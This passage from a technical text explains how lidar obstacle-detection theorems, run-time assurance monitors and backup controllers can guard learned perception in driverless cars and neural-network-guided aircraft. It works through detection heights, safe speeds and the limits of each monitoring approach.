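where h is the height of the sensor and ξ is the beam's angle below the horizontal. Take a sensor 2.184 m above the ground, as in Waymo's public driving data, and suppose three neighbouring beams point down at 4.3, 4.0 and 3.7 degrees. The first hits the ground at 29.05 m. At 30 m, the other two are 8.6 cm and 24.4 cm above the ground. Both hit a box 30 cm tall, so the program detects it. Only one hits a box 15 cm tall, and the slope from the last ground point is just 5.2 degrees, so the program mistakes the box for part of the road.

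An engineer can repeat this calculation for every beam and distance. With the real sensor's beam angles, the minimum detectable height was below 0.5 m everywhere within its 75 m range. A standing adult is well above this limit, and so is a child in a costume that appears in no training set. Someone lying on the road may be below it at some distances. No comparable theorem gives a height and distance at which a neural detector is guaranteed to detect someone.

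The theorem has conditions of its own:

- Each beam must return a measurable reflection from the first solid object it meets. Fog, rain, smoke and dust can prevent this, as can very absorbent, transparent or mirror-like surfaces.
- The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it. At 75 m, this means about 18 cm.
- At least one beam must hit the ground in front of the obstacle, which excludes anything closer than 6.7 m. A car would need further sensors for this area.

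Bansal and colleagues extended the result to sloping obstacles, sloping roads, objects raised above the ground and small measurement errors. But the proof covers only the separation of obstacles from the ground. The complete program also filters out noise and groups points into objects, and an error in these later steps could still lose an obstacle.

The researchers then tested the complete program on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's data. Of 98,224 labelled objects, 7,565 were outside the excluded area near the car and posed a risk of collision. The automatic evaluation counted 7,402 of these as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to labels that were too large or out of place. In the other 10 cases, the program had split one vehicle into two. They concluded that the program had missed none of the 7,565 objects.

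This supports the theorem, although the same researchers judged the doubtful cases. The same object also appears in many successive measurements, as the 10 split vehicles show, so the sample is smaller than it looks and doesn't establish a miss rate below 3 in 7,565.

### Checking a learned driving system

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, used this detector to check a complete learned driving system, Baidu's Apollo 5.0. They had reviewed four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three, the automated system had not detected a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. The fourth was the Tempe crash, in which the system kept changing its label for the pedestrian.

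Apollo normally drives the car. The lidar program makes its own list of obstacles, and a second program checks whether Apollo has detected each of them. If Apollo has missed an obstacle that the car could hit, the car brakes. This applies the lidar rule suggested earlier for exposing missed pedestrians.

Braking helps only if the car is slow enough to stop within the detector's range. With braking strength a, a delay of L and a usable range of R, the highest safe speed is

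v = √((aL)² + 2aR) − aL

For the braking car, a is 6 m/s² and L is 0.2 seconds. A range of 75 m allows a speed of 28.8 m/s, or 104 km/h. (The published formula has the last term inside the square root, which would allow 30 m/s, but the car needs 81 m to stop from that speed.) If fog reduces the range to 30 m, the limit falls to 17.8 m/s, or 64 km/h.

Bansal and colleagues prove that, below this speed, the car avoids every stationary obstacle that Apollo misses, provided the obstacle is tall enough and the conditions of the detection theorem hold. The proof also assumes that data always arrive on time and without loss. It doesn't cover a pedestrian who walks into the car's path, though early braking would reduce the collision speed.

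Apollo and the checking program can also both miss an obstacle if they depend on the same lidar and fog absorbs its pulses. The checking program protects against errors in how the learned software interprets the data, but if the data contain no trace of the obstacle, only another kind of sensor can detect it.

### Handing over control on a taxiway

The arrangement with Apollo is an example of run-time assurance. An unverified high-performance controller runs the machine in normal conditions, while a simpler monitor checks for danger and switches control to a trusted backup when necessary. A shield usually corrects single actions, but here the backup takes over completely. The switch must happen while the machine is still in a state from which the backup can keep it safe.

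In 2020, a team led by Collins Aerospace demonstrated an aircraft that used a neural network to taxi. They surrounded the network with several different monitors and used formal methods to generate some of the critical software. The system kept the aircraft safe even when the network had defects.

A simplified calculation shows when such a monitor has to act. Suppose an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 8 m of the centreline. The backup reacts in 0.5 seconds, then brakes in a straight line at 2 m/s², so the aircraft needs 2.5 + 6.25 = 8.75 m to stop. If it is heading 10 degrees away from the centreline, it moves 1.5 m sideways over this distance. With a position error of up to 1 m, the backup must take over when the measured offset reaches 5.5 m. At 35 degrees, the aircraft moves 5 m sideways, so the backup must take over at 2 m.

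The calculation does not specify the source of the measured offset. If the source is the taxiing network, the monitor cannot detect the most important failure, in which the network reports that the aircraft is on the centreline when it is, for example, 7 m to the side. An independent sensor also only estimates the offset, but its errors have different causes.

| What the monitor uses | What it can detect | What it can miss |
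|---|---|---|
| The network's position estimate | Steering that is wrong for the estimated position | A wrong estimate |
| Patterns inside the network | Images similar to ones that caused errors before | New kinds of error |
| Satellite and inertial navigation with a map of the taxiway | A large deviation from the centreline | A vehicle parked on the taxiway |
| Lidar | An object above the detectable height | A deviation onto flat grass |

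Satellite navigation has established methods for detecting its own faults, as described for landing aids. It doesn't necessarily make the camera redundant, because the monitor only needs to detect large deviations, while the network has to follow the line closely. The run-time guard for TaxiNet, which uses patterns inside the network, depends on the same camera and training data as the network.

### Monitors for unfamiliar images and conditions

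Other monitors try to detect when the network is operating outside the conditions for which there is evidence that it works. One method trains a second network to compress and reconstruct images. It learns to do this well for images like those in its training set, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar image. Another method compares the values inside the perception network with those recorded during training, as in the monitor proposed for the Audi steering network.

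These monitors have a similar gap. Engineers can define a distance from the training data, but that distance has no fixed relation to whether the network's answer is right. For example, the network may correctly handle a road with unusual advertising but miss a pedestrian in an ordinary street. Engineers can only test the monitor on samples, including unfamiliar images they have thought of.

The threshold is also hard to set. At 20 images a second, a monitor that wrongly rejects 1 image in 1,000 raises a false alarm every 50 seconds on average. Requiring several rejections in a row makes false alarms rarer but delays the response. Such monitors are useful for slowing a machine down or collecting new training data, but their warnings provide only weak support for a guarantee.

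Parts of the operational design domain are easier to monitor when other instruments can measure them, such as the light levels and sun angles in the landing contracts. A map can also show whether a car has left the permitted area. The car from the previous example could measure how far its lidar reaches in fog and slow down accordingly. Mitra and colleagues list an approach that uses Scenic and VerifAI, the simulation tools described earlier, to monitor cars and taxiing aircraft at run time. A monitor of this kind can reliably detect that it is too dark, but not that runway markings are too worn for the network.

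### Why a street is harder than a factory

A factory scanner can treat every object in its zone as a person because the zone is small and usually empty. The same rule is impractical on a street. The braking car takes 2.7 seconds to stop from 15 m/s, including its reaction time, and a pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s covers 4.3 m in that time. To rule out a collision with anyone who might step into the road, the car would have to brake for every person within 4.3 m of its path, including people walking along the pavement.

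A pedestrian 1.5 m from a car's path can reach it in 0.94 seconds. The car can stop within that time only if it is travelling at 4.4 m/s (16 km/h) or less. A delivery robot could work within that limit, but city traffic is much faster, so drivers rely on people on the pavement not stepping out. A driverless car has to make similar predictions, and it helps to know whether an object is an adult, a child or a lamp post. The interlock can therefore do without a definition of a pedestrian only where the machine can still do its job while treating all objects alike.

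False stops are another drawback. A warehouse truck that stops for a plastic sheet loses a few seconds, but a car that brakes fully for a plastic bag on a motorway may cause the car behind to hit it. Bansal and colleagues' theorem limits missed obstacles but not false alarms, and they leave reducing them to future work. A safety scanner can reduce false alarms by requiring several successive scans to register an object. At 30 milliseconds per scan, requiring five scans instead of one adds 0.12 seconds, during which a person walks another 19 cm and a car at 30 m/s travels 3.6 m.

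An aircraft in flight can't be made safe by switching off its motors. Its backup has to keep it flying, which also requires information about where it can fly safely. The automatic ground collision avoidance system in US Air Force F-16 fighters shows that such a backup is possible for some hazards. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map, and if a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The system has saved several pilots. It doesn't have to recognise a mountain in an image, but it can't avoid an obstacle that is missing from its map.

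For a camera-guided landing, the usual backup is to break off the approach and climb. An aircraft descending at 3 degrees and 35 m/s loses 1.8 m of height each second, so it drops 5.5 m if it takes three seconds to start climbing. The monitor must therefore act well before touchdown, and the backup needs a safe climb path that doesn't depend on the failed camera. Climbing only postpones the landing, so if the camera still can't find the runway on the next approach, the aircraft needs a pilot, another landing aid or another airport before it runs out of fuel.
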